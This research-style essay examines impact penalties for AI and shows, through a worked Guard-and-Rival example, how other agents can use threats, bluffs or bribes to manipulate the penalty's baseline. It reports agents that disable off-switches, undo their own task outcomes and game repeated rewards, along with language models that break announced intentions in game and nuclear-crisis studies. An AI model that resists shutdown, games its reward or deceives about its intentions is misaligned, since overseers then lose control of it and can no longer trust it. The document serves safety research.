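# How other agents can manipulate the baseline of an impact-limited AI

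## Impact penalties and the comparison with doing nothing

An impact-limited AI is an agent that loses reward for changing the world. Its designers give it a task and subtract an impact penalty from its reward. The penalty grows with the distance between the actual world and a baseline, which is usually the world as it would be if the agent did nothing. AI safety researchers developed the idea mostly between 2017 and 2021, hoping to stop a capable agent from doing large-scale damage while pursuing a carelessly written goal.

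Other agents, human and artificial, would still act in the world where the AI does nothing, and what they would do there helps determine the penalty. An agent that understands this can choose its plans, promises or timing to change how the AI acts, which is called baseline manipulation. Whether this works depends on the details of the penalty, and most of all on which version of "doing nothing" the designers chose.

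### Why penalise impact at all

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) motivates limiting an AI's impact with three example goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would pursue all three roughly as intended, but a very powerful one could meet them by seizing the Earth's resources for paperclip factories, shutting down the internet, or killing every cell in the patient's body. The standard fix is to add clauses to the goal, such as "do not kill anyone" and "do not imprison anyone", but the list has to grow with the AI's power because each new ability brings harms that nobody thought to write down. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed limiting the size of the AI's effects instead. An AI that makes a few more paperclips and otherwise leaves things alone is tolerable even if its goal is foolish.

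*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a reason to hope that impact penalties can work without a full account of human values. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so penalising large changes is a coarse substitute for listing everything that should stay as it is. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who did much of the later work, called the approach "minimalistic value alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, but conceded that an impact measure with no human preferences in it probably could not be useful.

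### The formula

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into parts that designers can choose separately. At each time step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here s is the state of the world and a is the agent's action. The task reward r measures how well the agent does its task. The baseline state s′ is the real or hypothetical state of the world with which s is compared. The deviation measure d quantifies the difference between s and s′, and β sets how much reward the agent loses for each unit of difference.

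Suppose an agent has to cross a room with a vase in the shortest path. Suppose also that going round loses the agent 1 point of reward, that breaking the vase or a few eggs counts as a deviation of 0.2, and that β is 20. The penalty for breaking the vase is then 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, which is more than the 1 point saved, so the agent goes round. An agent whose task is to make an omelette worth 50 points breaks the eggs despite the same penalty. A flat ban on irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however much reward it earned, which is why Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a constraint.

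The agent's behavior depends heavily on β, the weight on the impact penalty. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) loosely interprets this weight as the designers' estimate of how badly they may have specified the reward. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure of true performance hidden from the agent, but a designer working outside a toy environment has no such measure.

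### Three baselines and their faults

The literature uses three main baselines:

- The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent was switched on.
- The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action.

"Doing nothing" means taking the no-op, an action with the same effect as the agent being off for that step. In a room where only the agent moves, the starting state and the initial inaction baseline are the same. They differ once something else moves, and Krakovna and colleagues built two small gridworlds (boards on which an agent moves one square at a time) to show how.

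In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each action, and a hungry human eats it at the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere, and it gets there equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Under the starting-state baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a change, so the agent has a reason to stop the human from eating it, which is called interference. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the two more refined deviation measures scored 0, so here the penalty made things worse. Both inaction baselines prevented interference. The human also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty.

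*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later gave interference an exact definition. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the impact term left, any behaviour scores better than the baseline policy of doing nothing. The paper proves that its version of the penalty, with the initial inaction baseline, creates no such incentive when the world is deterministic. The problem is harder when chance is involved. On AXRP, Krakovna gave the example of a human who has a 10% probability of coming in to eat the sushi. The agent should leave the dish alone if the human was going to come, and should not destroy it if the human was not. An average over the two possibilities is the wrong thing to compare with, and she had no satisfactory answer to the problem.

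The baseline is what happens by default, good or bad. If the agent stays idle and something terrible happens, that does not count as the agent's impact. This is why an agent with an inaction baseline leaves the human's meal alone. It also means that the baseline includes everyone else's behaviour, regardless of its merits.

The vase environment exposes a fault in the initial inaction baseline. A vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Had the agent done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent is penalised at every step. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step in an episode of 20 steps. An agent that rescues the vase at step 2 and then stands still loses 18 points over the rest of the run. An agent that collects the 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt soon stops losing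 points. Several of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested produced this behaviour, which they call offsetting. The task reward contributes to the problem because it rewards removing the vase from the belt, not keeping it intact. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version of the environment, the agent repeatedly took the vase off and put it back to collect more reward, until she arranged the belt so that the agent could not catch up with the vase.

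Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove offsetting. It penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. After the rescue, the comparison world also contains a rescued vase, so doing nothing brings no penalty. They also wanted to allow for the responses of other agents, such as humans. The baseline restarts from the present at every step, so it includes whatever people have done so far in reaction to the AI.

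Restarting the comparison at each step can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is the inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state on. The agent makes one forecast from the state its action produced and another from the state the no-op would have produced. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent receives the penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

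Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an off-switch that will end the agent's run unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose the penalty tracks only the agent's ability to stay on, which is worth 1 point per step, with each later step discounted by a factor γ of 0.996. Disabling the switch at the first step is then worth 1/(1 − γ), or 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch afterwards. The penalty is the difference, 1. With rollouts, the agent compares staying on with being off, and the penalty is 250. Their learning agent without rollouts disabled the switch in the corresponding gridworld.

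Rollouts still miss something. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout charges for the vase when the agent opens the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. One step later the open door and the coming breakage belong to the stepwise baseline, and closing the door saves nothing. Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives a nastier case. A car accelerates towards its destination, and from then on the no-op carries it through a red light and into a pedestrian. Braking is now the departure from the baseline. (Stuart Armstrong replied that the stepwise penalty is also inconsistent over time.)

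Doing nothing can be a poor standard for comparison. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road the default outcome of doing nothing is always a crash, so a driving agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The initial inaction baseline has the same weakness if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. Rollouts of no-ops also give a poor measure of any action that needs a follow-up. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, the agent may jump but cannot plan its landing.

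Krakovna at first preferred the stepwise baseline, but by 2020 she had gone back to initial inaction. She argued that some undoing is desirable, such as closing the door, and that a task reward given in every state where the vase is intact will prevent the undesirable kind. Lindner and colleagues objected that a reward large enough to protect the finished task may also lead the agent to ignore the side effects of finishing it. They added that many tasks have no finishing state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after completion has a reason to resist being shut down. They concluded that the field needed a new baseline, and judging by these examples, they were right.

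### Measuring the deviation

The deviation measure determines which differences from the baseline are penalized. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, under the heading "twenty billion questions". Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without changing many of these. But counting differences doesn't account for how important each one is. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, relay an argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial compared with that shift.

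Later measures look at options. Define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as γ raised to the number of steps that the best route takes, so that it is near 1 for a state close by and 0 for one that the agent can never reach. The simplest penalty is then 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This hits its maximum at the first irreversible act, and breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability repairs that by averaging the loss over all states x in the set S of possible states:

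d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

If breaking a vase puts half of all states permanently out of reach, and γ is 1, the deviation is 0.5. In a third gridworld, where the agent has to push a box out of its way, relative reachability led it to push the box along a wall rather than into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. The simple measure failed in this gridworld with every baseline.

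Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. Take a set Q of auxiliary reward functions q, and let V_q(s) be the most reward that the agent could collect from state s if q were its goal. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the deviation is the average change in these abilities:

d(s; s′) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_q |V_q(s′) − V_q(s)|

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what anyone wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, thirty at a time by default, and found that as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. They attribute this to correlation between an agent's abilities to achieve different goals, so an agent that wrecks the factory floor becomes worse at nearly everything.

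Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes this point about attainable utility and its relatives. Harm to a stranger counts only to the extent that it changes what the agent could do. Turner, commenting on Krakovna's post, gave the example of a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never show up in the calculation.

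The two formulas also differ in which changes they penalise. Relative reachability, with its max(…, 0), counts only losses, while attainable utility, with its absolute value, counts gains as well. Penalising an agent for becoming more capable can deter it from avoiding shutdown. If the agent would be switched off if it did nothing, then avoiding shutdown increases its options, which a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this with the initial inaction baseline, where agents penalised only for losses disabled the off-switch and agents penalised for every change left it alone. But penalising every change means that improvements are penalised as much as damage. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work, and a penalty on all change would discourage it from doing so.

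Designers in 2025 and 2026 use such penalties as one part of a larger system. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) ranks a form of attainable utility fourth among five objectives. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) combine a side-effect penalty with a reward for rescuing others. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) penalize language-model agents for departing from a no-op or a deferring action, and increase the penalty after failures. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have studied irreversible actions by language-model agents mostly when evaluating a system and seldom when training it.

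### The world in which the AI was never switched on

Armstrong and Levinstein's own framework is older than the gridworlds and more general. The AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is the task reward, R the penalty and μ the weight on it. They require u to have an upper bound that is not too hard to approach, and they leave R without one. Suppose u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 10. Any plan with R above 0.1 then scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing, however many paperclips it yields. If u paid a point per paperclip without limit, a large enough factory could buy its way past any penalty.

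Their baseline is the world in which the AI never came on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the switching-on signal, an event X, travels down a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty compares the probabilities of future worlds given X with their probabilities given not-X. One version takes the largest gap, over all combinations of values V of the many variables:

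R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

This particular R can never exceed 1, so in practice μ would have to serve the purpose of the missing bound. Using probabilities has a clear benefit, though. If the AI's choice of breakfast for a capricious voter happens to swing a close election, the effect is large but unpredictable, so the two probabilities stay close together.

Setting μ is hard. The obvious procedure is to start with a huge value, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous on the next one. There may even be no safe setting, because people could report and discuss the mere fact that an AI did something, which could affect economic policy or the development of AI.

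That difficulty comes from other people's reactions, and people would react in the not-X world too. If the signal failed, the operators would probably notice and try to switch the AI on again. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box, mainly so that nobody can see whether it is running, and they mention techniques for making it disregard later attempts to start it. They leave the details for elsewhere.

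## How another agent's plans enter the comparison

Operators who try to restart a silent AI are reacting to its silence, but the standard formulas have no separate term for such reactions. Researchers usually treat other agents' actions as part of the "environment", in the same way as natural processes such as weather.

Koen Holtman objected to this in the comments on Vika's post, arguing that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more power-seeking agents with different goals share an environment. He wanted models that could include at least two players. Turner replied that a minimal safe design shouldn't need to account for other agents' power, only to stop the AI from gaining much of its own, though he added that he was also thinking about the many-player case. Such a design may be enough to keep one AI weak, but it doesn't deal with a second player who understands the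 penalty and exploits it.

### The penalty with a second player

Call the impact-limited agent Guard and the other agent Rival. Rival's response policy, written σ, lists what Rival would do after each thing Guard might do, including the no-op. Let w(a, σ(a)) be the world that results when Guard takes action a and Rival responds. Guard's score for a is then

U(a) = r(a, σ(a)) − β · d(w(a, σ(a)); w(no-op, σ(no-op)))

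where r is the task reward, as before. Guard takes the action with the highest score. Doing nothing never costs it a penalty, since the two worlds are then the same.

Rival's policy appears on both sides of the semicolon. Its response if Guard stays idle, σ(no-op), helps determine the baseline, and its response if Guard acts, σ(a), helps determine the world that Guard compares with that baseline. By changing either response, Rival can raise or lower the penalty on the same action without tampering with Guard's code. If Guard makes a single decision and forecasts to the end of the encounter, the initial inaction baseline and the stepwise baseline with rollouts give the same comparison. The starting-state baseline doesn't depend on σ(no-op), because Rival's later actions can't change the starting state, but the comparison still depends on σ(a).

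Guard protects ten machines. When it blocks an attack, it earns 1.25 points for each machine this keeps Rival from taking, up to a cap of 5. It earns nothing for staying idle. Its block is all or nothing, so it cannot save only some of the machines under attack. Impact is the number of machines whose state differs from the baseline, and β is 1.

Rival would seize four machines if Guard did nothing. If Guard blocks, all ten stay where they are, so the two worlds differ in four machines. Blocking earns 4 × 1.25 = 5 points and loses 4, for a score of +1. Doing nothing scores 0, so Guard blocks.

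The margin is thin because Guard loses points for succeeding. It leaves the ten machines as it found them, but four of them would have been lost by default, so keeping them counts as a departure from that default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes the side-effects literature, which uses its baseline to measure impact, from some other work that uses a baseline as a standard for judging performance. A more destructive Rival makes a successful defence look better against a standard of performance, but it makes the same defence count as a larger impact against an impact baseline, so Guard loses more points.

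### What counts as manipulation

Let σ₀(a) be what Rival would most want to do once Guard has taken action a and Rival can no longer influence Guard's choice. In the example, under σ₀, Rival seizes four machines if Guard is idle and goes home if Guard blocks.

Baseline manipulation is choosing a response policy, or timing a move, to change another agent's impact penalty. Rival can use a response policy by adopting some σ that differs from σ₀ after at least one of Guard's actions, or by leading Guard to expect such a policy. Rival benefits because the difference changes d, and therefore what Guard does. Rival can also time a move to change the state from which Guard makes its comparison.

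Suppose Rival announces that if Guard blocks the attack, Rival will repaint two of the other six machines, whose colour matters to no one. The world after a block would then differ from the baseline in six machines, the four that Rival failed to seize and the two it repainted. Blocking would score 5 − 6 = −1, so Guard stays idle, and Rival takes the four machines without repainting any.

Ordinary opposition can have the same effect. If Rival had a use for six machines and planned to take them, blocking would save all six, earning Guard the capped 5 points but losing it 6 through the impact penalty. Guard would stay idle even if Rival had never heard of impact penalties, so the penalty would have failed without anyone manipulating it. An observer who cannot read Rival's intentions can still ask whether Rival would have a reason to carry out the plan if nobody heard about it beforehand. Rival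 might have one for seizing machines, but not for repainting them after a failed raid.

A threat against Guard's task reward is also a different problem, because it works on r and would work just as well on an agent with β = 0. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) deals with such threats, in which a third party, Alice, tries to coerce an AI agent that acts for Bob. It proposes giving the agent an additional goal that Bob doesn't care about, so that Alice aims her threats there. If the agent refuses and Alice follows through, Bob loses nothing he values. An impact penalty accidentally gives Guard something similar, a sensitivity to paint that its owners don't share. But the penalty doesn't deflect threats, because Rival can still threaten what the owners value and can now make threats involving paint as well.

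Rival could even deter Guard by offering a benefit. If it had promised to upgrade two machines for free after a block, the count would again be six and the score −1. An ordinary agent would welcome the offer. This tactic works only if the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, as Guard's does.

Lastly, an agent can game its own penalty. If its designers have excused it from responsibility for human reactions, it might persuade a person to do the damage for it. Guard instead calculates its penalty honestly and acts on the result, and following its formula more faithfully would only make it easier for other agents to steer.

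### What the manipulator needs

Rival has to know what Guard's measure counts. If the measure ignored colour, the promise to repaint would have no effect. Armstrong and Levinstein list relative transparency to humans as an advantage of their formula, since the AI's task can be simple and the intent of low impact is plain to see. That intent would be equally plain to Rival. A Rival without access to the formula could learn what Guard counts by mounting attacks of different sizes and watching which ones Guard blocks.

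Rival's promise also works only if Guard's options score close together. Guard's margin for blocking is 1, so a promise to change one extra machine lowers the score to 0 and leaves Guard indifferent, and a promise to change two makes Guard prefer not to block. If the block earned 20 points, Guard would still come out 10 ahead even if Rival promised to change every remaining machine. The weight on the penalty matters as much as the reward. With β at 0.1, blocking scores 4.6, and a promise to change all six of the other machines lowers that only to 4. Designers raise β to make an agent careful, but each increase also gives other agents more leverage over it.

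This problem is acute in Armstrong and Levinstein's framework. Its general form bounds the task reward but not the penalty, so anyone able to promise a large enough change can make the penalty outweigh any task reward.

Finally, Guard has to believe the promise, but the promise does not have to be true. Guard cannot act and also observe what would happen if it did nothing, so it relies on a forecast. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI in their scheme calculates the penalty from its own probability estimates, and they worry about an AI that modifies those estimates. Other agents can also modify them through what they tell the AI.

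Suppose Guard thinks there is a probability p that Rival would repaint x machines after a block, and that it averages the penalty over the possibilities. It then expects to lose 4 + px points. When px is greater than 1, this loss exceeds the 5 points it would earn. A promise to repaint two machines therefore works if Guard thinks the probability is above 1/2, and a promise to repaint all six works if Guard thinks it is above 1/6. The calculation depends on Guard's beliefs about Rival, not on Rival's real intentions, so a bluff works as well as a real plan if Guard finds it equally convincing.

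A bluff may also go undetected for a long time. If Rival only pretends that it would repaint machines after a block, and Guard doesn't block, nothing exposes the bluff. Rival runs more risk if it claims that it would seize six machines from an idle Guard and then takes four, because Guard can see the difference and may discount the claim next time.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of how well AI systems forecast an opponent who may be bluffing. Payne had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded) play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and separately chose an action. Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time. Claude's matched in 84% of cases at low stakes, which built trust, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually went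 further than it had announced. In one game, GPT-5.2 built a record of restraint over 18 turns and launched a nuclear attack on the 19th. In another game against GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote that its opponent's pattern of crying wolf might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only a threat.

The average forecasting error ranged from 85 to 149 points on an escalation ladder that goes up to 1,000. That is respectable, but Guard's decision depends on two machines out of ten.

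### Why the promises cost so little

Guard either acts or stays idle, so part of Rival's policy always goes unused. Rival can encourage Guard to stay idle with a promise that takes effect only if Guard blocks, and it never has to keep that promise while Guard stays idle. It can also encourage Guard to act with a promise that takes effect only if Guard stays idle. For example, if Rival wants Guard to switch off three machines, it can promise to switch them off itself if Guard doesn't. The count is then the same either way, so Guard needs only a slight reason to switch them off, and once it does, Rival doesn't have to.

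The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) wrote that "a promise is costly when it succeeds, and a threat is costly when it ..." Rival's undertaking to repaint machines is a threat in his sense, because it is conditional on something Rival doesn't want. He added that an oversized threat is likely to be superfluous rather than costly, because nobody has to carry it out when it works.

Offers of payment can be free in the same way. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider who cannot change the rules of a game or punish the players, and can only promise them money if certain outcomes occur. In one example, two agents each choose between a fast server and a slow one. The fast server is worth 6 to an agent who has it alone, and the slow one is worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value to each agent. The outsider wants them to choose different servers, so it promises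 agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast server, and agent 2 the same amount if both choose the slow one.

Agent 1 now does better on the fast server whatever agent 2 does, getting 13 instead of 4 or 6 instead of 2. Agent 2 likewise does better on the slow server, getting 4 instead of 3 or 12 instead of 6. They therefore choose different servers, neither condition for payment is met, and the outsider pays nothing. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the cost of steering players to an outcome is the sum of what each could gain by deviating from it alone. It therefore costs nothing to bring about a Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no player would gain by deviating alone.

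By the same theorem, Rival would have to give Guard 1 point to bribe it to stay idle, because Guard gains 1 by blocking. With the impact penalty, Rival can use a promise to lower Guard's score for blocking instead of raising its score for staying idle. If Guard then doesn't block, Rival never has to carry out the promise and gives up no points.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar trick, credited to Andrew Miller, against systems that settle questions of fact by vote. Each voter earns a reward P for siding with the majority. An attacker promises slightly more than P to everyone who votes for a falsehood, payable only if the falsehood loses. Voting for the falsehood then earns a voter more whichever side wins, because the voter collects the bribe if the truth wins and P if the falsehood wins. So everyone votes for the falsehood, it wins, and the attacker owes nothing.

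Such a promise takes little to make, but the manipulator has to look able to keep it, and Buterin discusses defences that increase the sum an attacker would have to show. The promise may also fail. Schelling lists several ways this can happen: the threatener may have misjudged the other side's preferences or failed to communicate the commitment, or the other side may have already committed itself and been unable to say so in time.

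Suppose the four machines are worth 4 to Rival, that it loses 1 for each machine it repaints, and that it always keeps its word. Let P now stand for the probability that Guard blocks despite the threat. If Rival threatens to repaint two machines, it gains 4 with probability 1 − P and loses 2 with probability P, which is better than making no threat as long as P is below two thirds. Threatening to repaint six is worthwhile only if P is below 0.4. The larger threat can work even if Guard thinks Rival is less likely to carry it out, but Rival loses more if Guard blocks anyway, so an honest Rival has some reason for moderation. A bluffing Rival's only reason for moderation is the risk that Guard will find an extravagant threat harder to believe.

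### Whether anyone would believe them

One objection is that once Guard has blocked the attack, Rival has no reason to repaint machines, since doing so would only lower its payoff by 2. A Guard that thinks about Rival's motives will therefore forecast σ₀, ignore the announcement and block to get its +1. The objection applies to every response policy that counts as manipulation here, because each has Rival do something at some point that it would not want to do when the time came.

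Reputation is the most familiar answer. If Rival expects to meet Guard again, or to meet other agents like it, then spending 2 points on paint today may secure 4 points in each later encounter. Game theorists' standard objection is that if both sides know which encounter is the last, Rival has no reason to keep its word then, so Guard won't believe it. That removes the reason to keep it in the encounter before, and so on back to the first. Their standard answer to this objection is that if Guard has even a small suspicion that Rival always follows through, Rival may find it worthwhile to do so for most of the series. Real agents also seldom know which encounter will be the last.

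A more direct answer is to have a program carry out Rival's promise automatically, so that Rival cannot change its mind. Blockchains provide the most developed examples. Sarenche, Tas and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Balance of Power*, analysed Ethereum, where participants called validators vote for the newest block of transactions. Validators earn the full reward for a vote only if the proposer of the next block includes it. That proposer can announce in advance that it will include only votes for the older, parent block. Validators who want the reward then vote for the parent, and the newest block drops out of the chain.

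The attacker needs a credible commitment that the validators know about, but it doesn't need a large stake in the network or bribes. Sarenche and colleagues show that complying is an equilibrium for validators who maximise their payoffs, and that the attacker keeps its own reward for including their votes. They add that over 90% of validators already run auxiliary software that someone could extend to communicate such commitments.

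Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) study what happens to such a network when anyone can use cheap bribery contracts that require no trust between the parties. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, implements and evaluates three types of contract. One lets a briber buy votes for a competing version of the chain, and the post puts the cost of an attack at under 0.09 ether.

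How far this carries over to Guard depends on what a contract can observe. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the outsider can see which actions the players chose and that the players believe the outsider will pay. A program can check validators' votes because validators sign them. It is harder for a program to verify whether Guard blocked a raid on a warehouse, though it may not be much harder if the machines are servers and Guard is software.

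Buterin noted that Bitcoin mining is open to the same zero-cost attack but had survived, perhaps because enough participants act from altruism that an attacker cannot be sure of winning. An attacker does not face this uncertainty with an agent that follows its impact formula exactly.

The objection also assumes that Guard will reason about motives, which an AI built on a language model may or may not do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six classic games. In each round the agents planned privately, made a non-binding announcement of what they intended to do, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest contribution, while Llama 4 Maverick broke its word 98.6% of the time in a game about whether to go to a bar that may be crowded. In the games where agents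 broke their word most often, those that did so had usually stated in their private plans that they would.

The models differed in how they treated other agents' announcements. Some took them as binding and others as non-binding. In mixed groups, this led to payoff gaps that lasted from the first round to the tenth, so the more trusting models did not correct themselves with experience. Repetition sometimes made the speakers more honest. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and 6% in the second, though the rate later settled between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 became less honest over time in a game where one player has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff. A designer who wants to know whether Guard would fall for a bluff has to test that particular model against the likely opponents.

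Threats can also backfire. In Payne's simulations, they provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. This is somewhat reassuring, but those models had no impact penalty. Guard, as specified, compares −1 with 0 and stays idle.

On balance, the objection holds against a stranger who meets Guard once, can only talk, and faces a Guard that considers motives. It is much weaker against an opponent with a record to protect or a contract to point to. (Guard's designers could also have it ignore threats as a matter of policy.)

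### When each side predicts the other

So far Rival has announced a policy and Guard has responded to it. If neither has made a commitment and each tries to predict the other, it becomes hard to determine what would happen in the no-op world.

Suppose Rival wants only four machines, and taking two more isn't worth the trouble. It still considers a plan to seize six if Guard stays idle, because Guard would then score −1 for blocking. Guard predicts the plan and stays idle. But if Guard is sure to stay idle, Rival would rather take four. Guard predicts that too and blocks, so Rival returns to the plan for six, and the forecast of the no-op world keeps changing.

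One game-theoretic solution is to look for a pair of plans that are each best given the other. Assume that a blocked attack is worth 0 to Rival whatever its size. Then Guard blocks in every such pair, because if there were any chance of Guard staying idle, Rival would strictly prefer to take four, and Guard should block a plan to take four. The larger plan helps Rival only if Guard believes in it before choosing, so the side that first commits to a policy where the other can see it determines what the baseline contains.

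Imagining that the AI was never switched on doesn't remove the problem, because other agents may have made their plans expecting that it would be. *Acausal trade barriers*, a forum post that Armstrong and Levinstein cite when discussing attempts to restart the AI, gives an example. Clippy values paperclips and Stapley values staples. They cannot communicate, but they reason identically and both know it. Each can make either one of the item it values or ten of the item the other values. Since they will make the same choice, both choose to make ten for the other.

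The post then subtracts from Clippy's utility whatever it would expect if Clippy had never been switched on, and does the same for Stapley. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy exists, so it would make the ten paperclips either way. Subtracting them leaves Clippy with a gain of about 0 from the arrangement, compared with 1 for making its own paperclip, and both agents stop cooperating. The post intends this as a way to stop AIs from colluding. It matters for an impact penalty because the world without Clippy still contains ten paperclips that resulted from a prediction about Clippy. One commenter raised the case of agents that can check whether their partner exists. Such agents could behave one way if the AI is on and another way if it is off, which gives them a separate way to manipulate the baseline.

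The other agents needn't be hostile. Turner said in a forum discussion that if an AI did nothing, people would quite plausibly conclude that the design didn't work and try another variant. A sufficiently similar successor would also predict what would happen if it did nothing and its makers adjusted and rebooted it. He asked where this chain of predictions would end, and with what conclusion.

In the example, the regress may never end. Suppose Rival is set on taking six machines, and Guard's owners would replace an idle Guard with an identical one before the attack arrived. If the replacement would block, all ten machines stay put whether or not the present Guard blocks, so it scores the full 5 for blocking and does so. If the replacement would stay idle, six machines go by default, blocking scores −1, and the present Guard stays idle too. Each Guard does whatever it expects the next one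 to do. It is consistent for all of them to block and also for all of them to stay idle, and the penalty doesn't determine which happens. If the owners are known to give up after some number of attempts, the last Guard has no successor and stays idle, and so does every Guard before it.

Turner thought that a stepwise comparison keeps the owners' decision to replace Guard out of the baseline. That is true for a single step, because the owners wouldn't replace Guard for pausing once. But an inaction rollout forecasts what happens if Guard stays idle for a long time, so the baseline again includes their decision to replace it.

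## Making effective countermeasures count as high impact

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask an impact-limited AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein say a single low-impact AI won't do it. If the AI does nothing, the asteroid hits, and a world where the asteroid is deflected and life goes on as before differs from that outcome in nearly every variable anyone could list. The AI's penalty for aiming the laser is therefore about as large as it can get, even though the AI only has to output a pair of coordinates.

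*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of their paper on the stepwise penalty, traces the problem to deviation measures that work like distances. An agent that causes an irreversible event A is penalized for the distance from the world without A to the world with it, and an agent that prevents A is penalized for the distance in the other direction. The two distances are equal, so deflecting the asteroid is penalized as much as sending it.

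A large enough reward would still make the agent deflect the asteroid, but the agent may then have an incentive to undo the rescue if it keeps comparing the actual world with the default one. Krakovna pointed out in a forum discussion that the default world contains no human activity after the impact, so everything people do after the rescue is a further departure from it.

*Low impact*, an Arbital article on AI alignment theory, describes a similar problem with using an AI to make a later catastrophe less likely. Success would change the fate of many galaxies, an impact so large that the measure might no longer separate careful plans from careless ones. The AI might also carry out the task in the way least likely to work, or take other steps to return the danger to its previous level.

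### A larger attack protects itself

Unlike an asteroid, Rival can choose the size of the threat. Suppose it plans to seize eight of Guard's ten machines. Saving eight would be worth 8 × 1.25 = 10 points, but Guard's reward is capped at 5. The penalty is 8, because blocking the raid keeps eight machines from being taken. Blocking therefore scores 5 − 8 = −3, while doing nothing scores 0. Guard lets Rival take all eight machines, even though it would have blocked a raid on four.

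| Machines Rival plans to seize | Score for blocking, reward capped at 5 | Score for blocking, no cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 − 2 = +0.5 | 2.5 − 2 = +0.5 |
| 4 | 5 − 4 = +1 | 5 − 4 = +1 |
| 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 6.25 − 5 = +1.25 |
| 6 | 5 − 6 = −1 | 7.5 − 6 = +1.5 |
| 8 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| 10 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 12.5 − 10 = +2.5 |

The effect comes from the cap. Without it, Guard earns 1.25 points and loses 1 for each machine it saves, so it gains 0.25 per machine and blocks raids of any size. With a cap of C, it stops blocking raids on more than C/β machines, which is five here.

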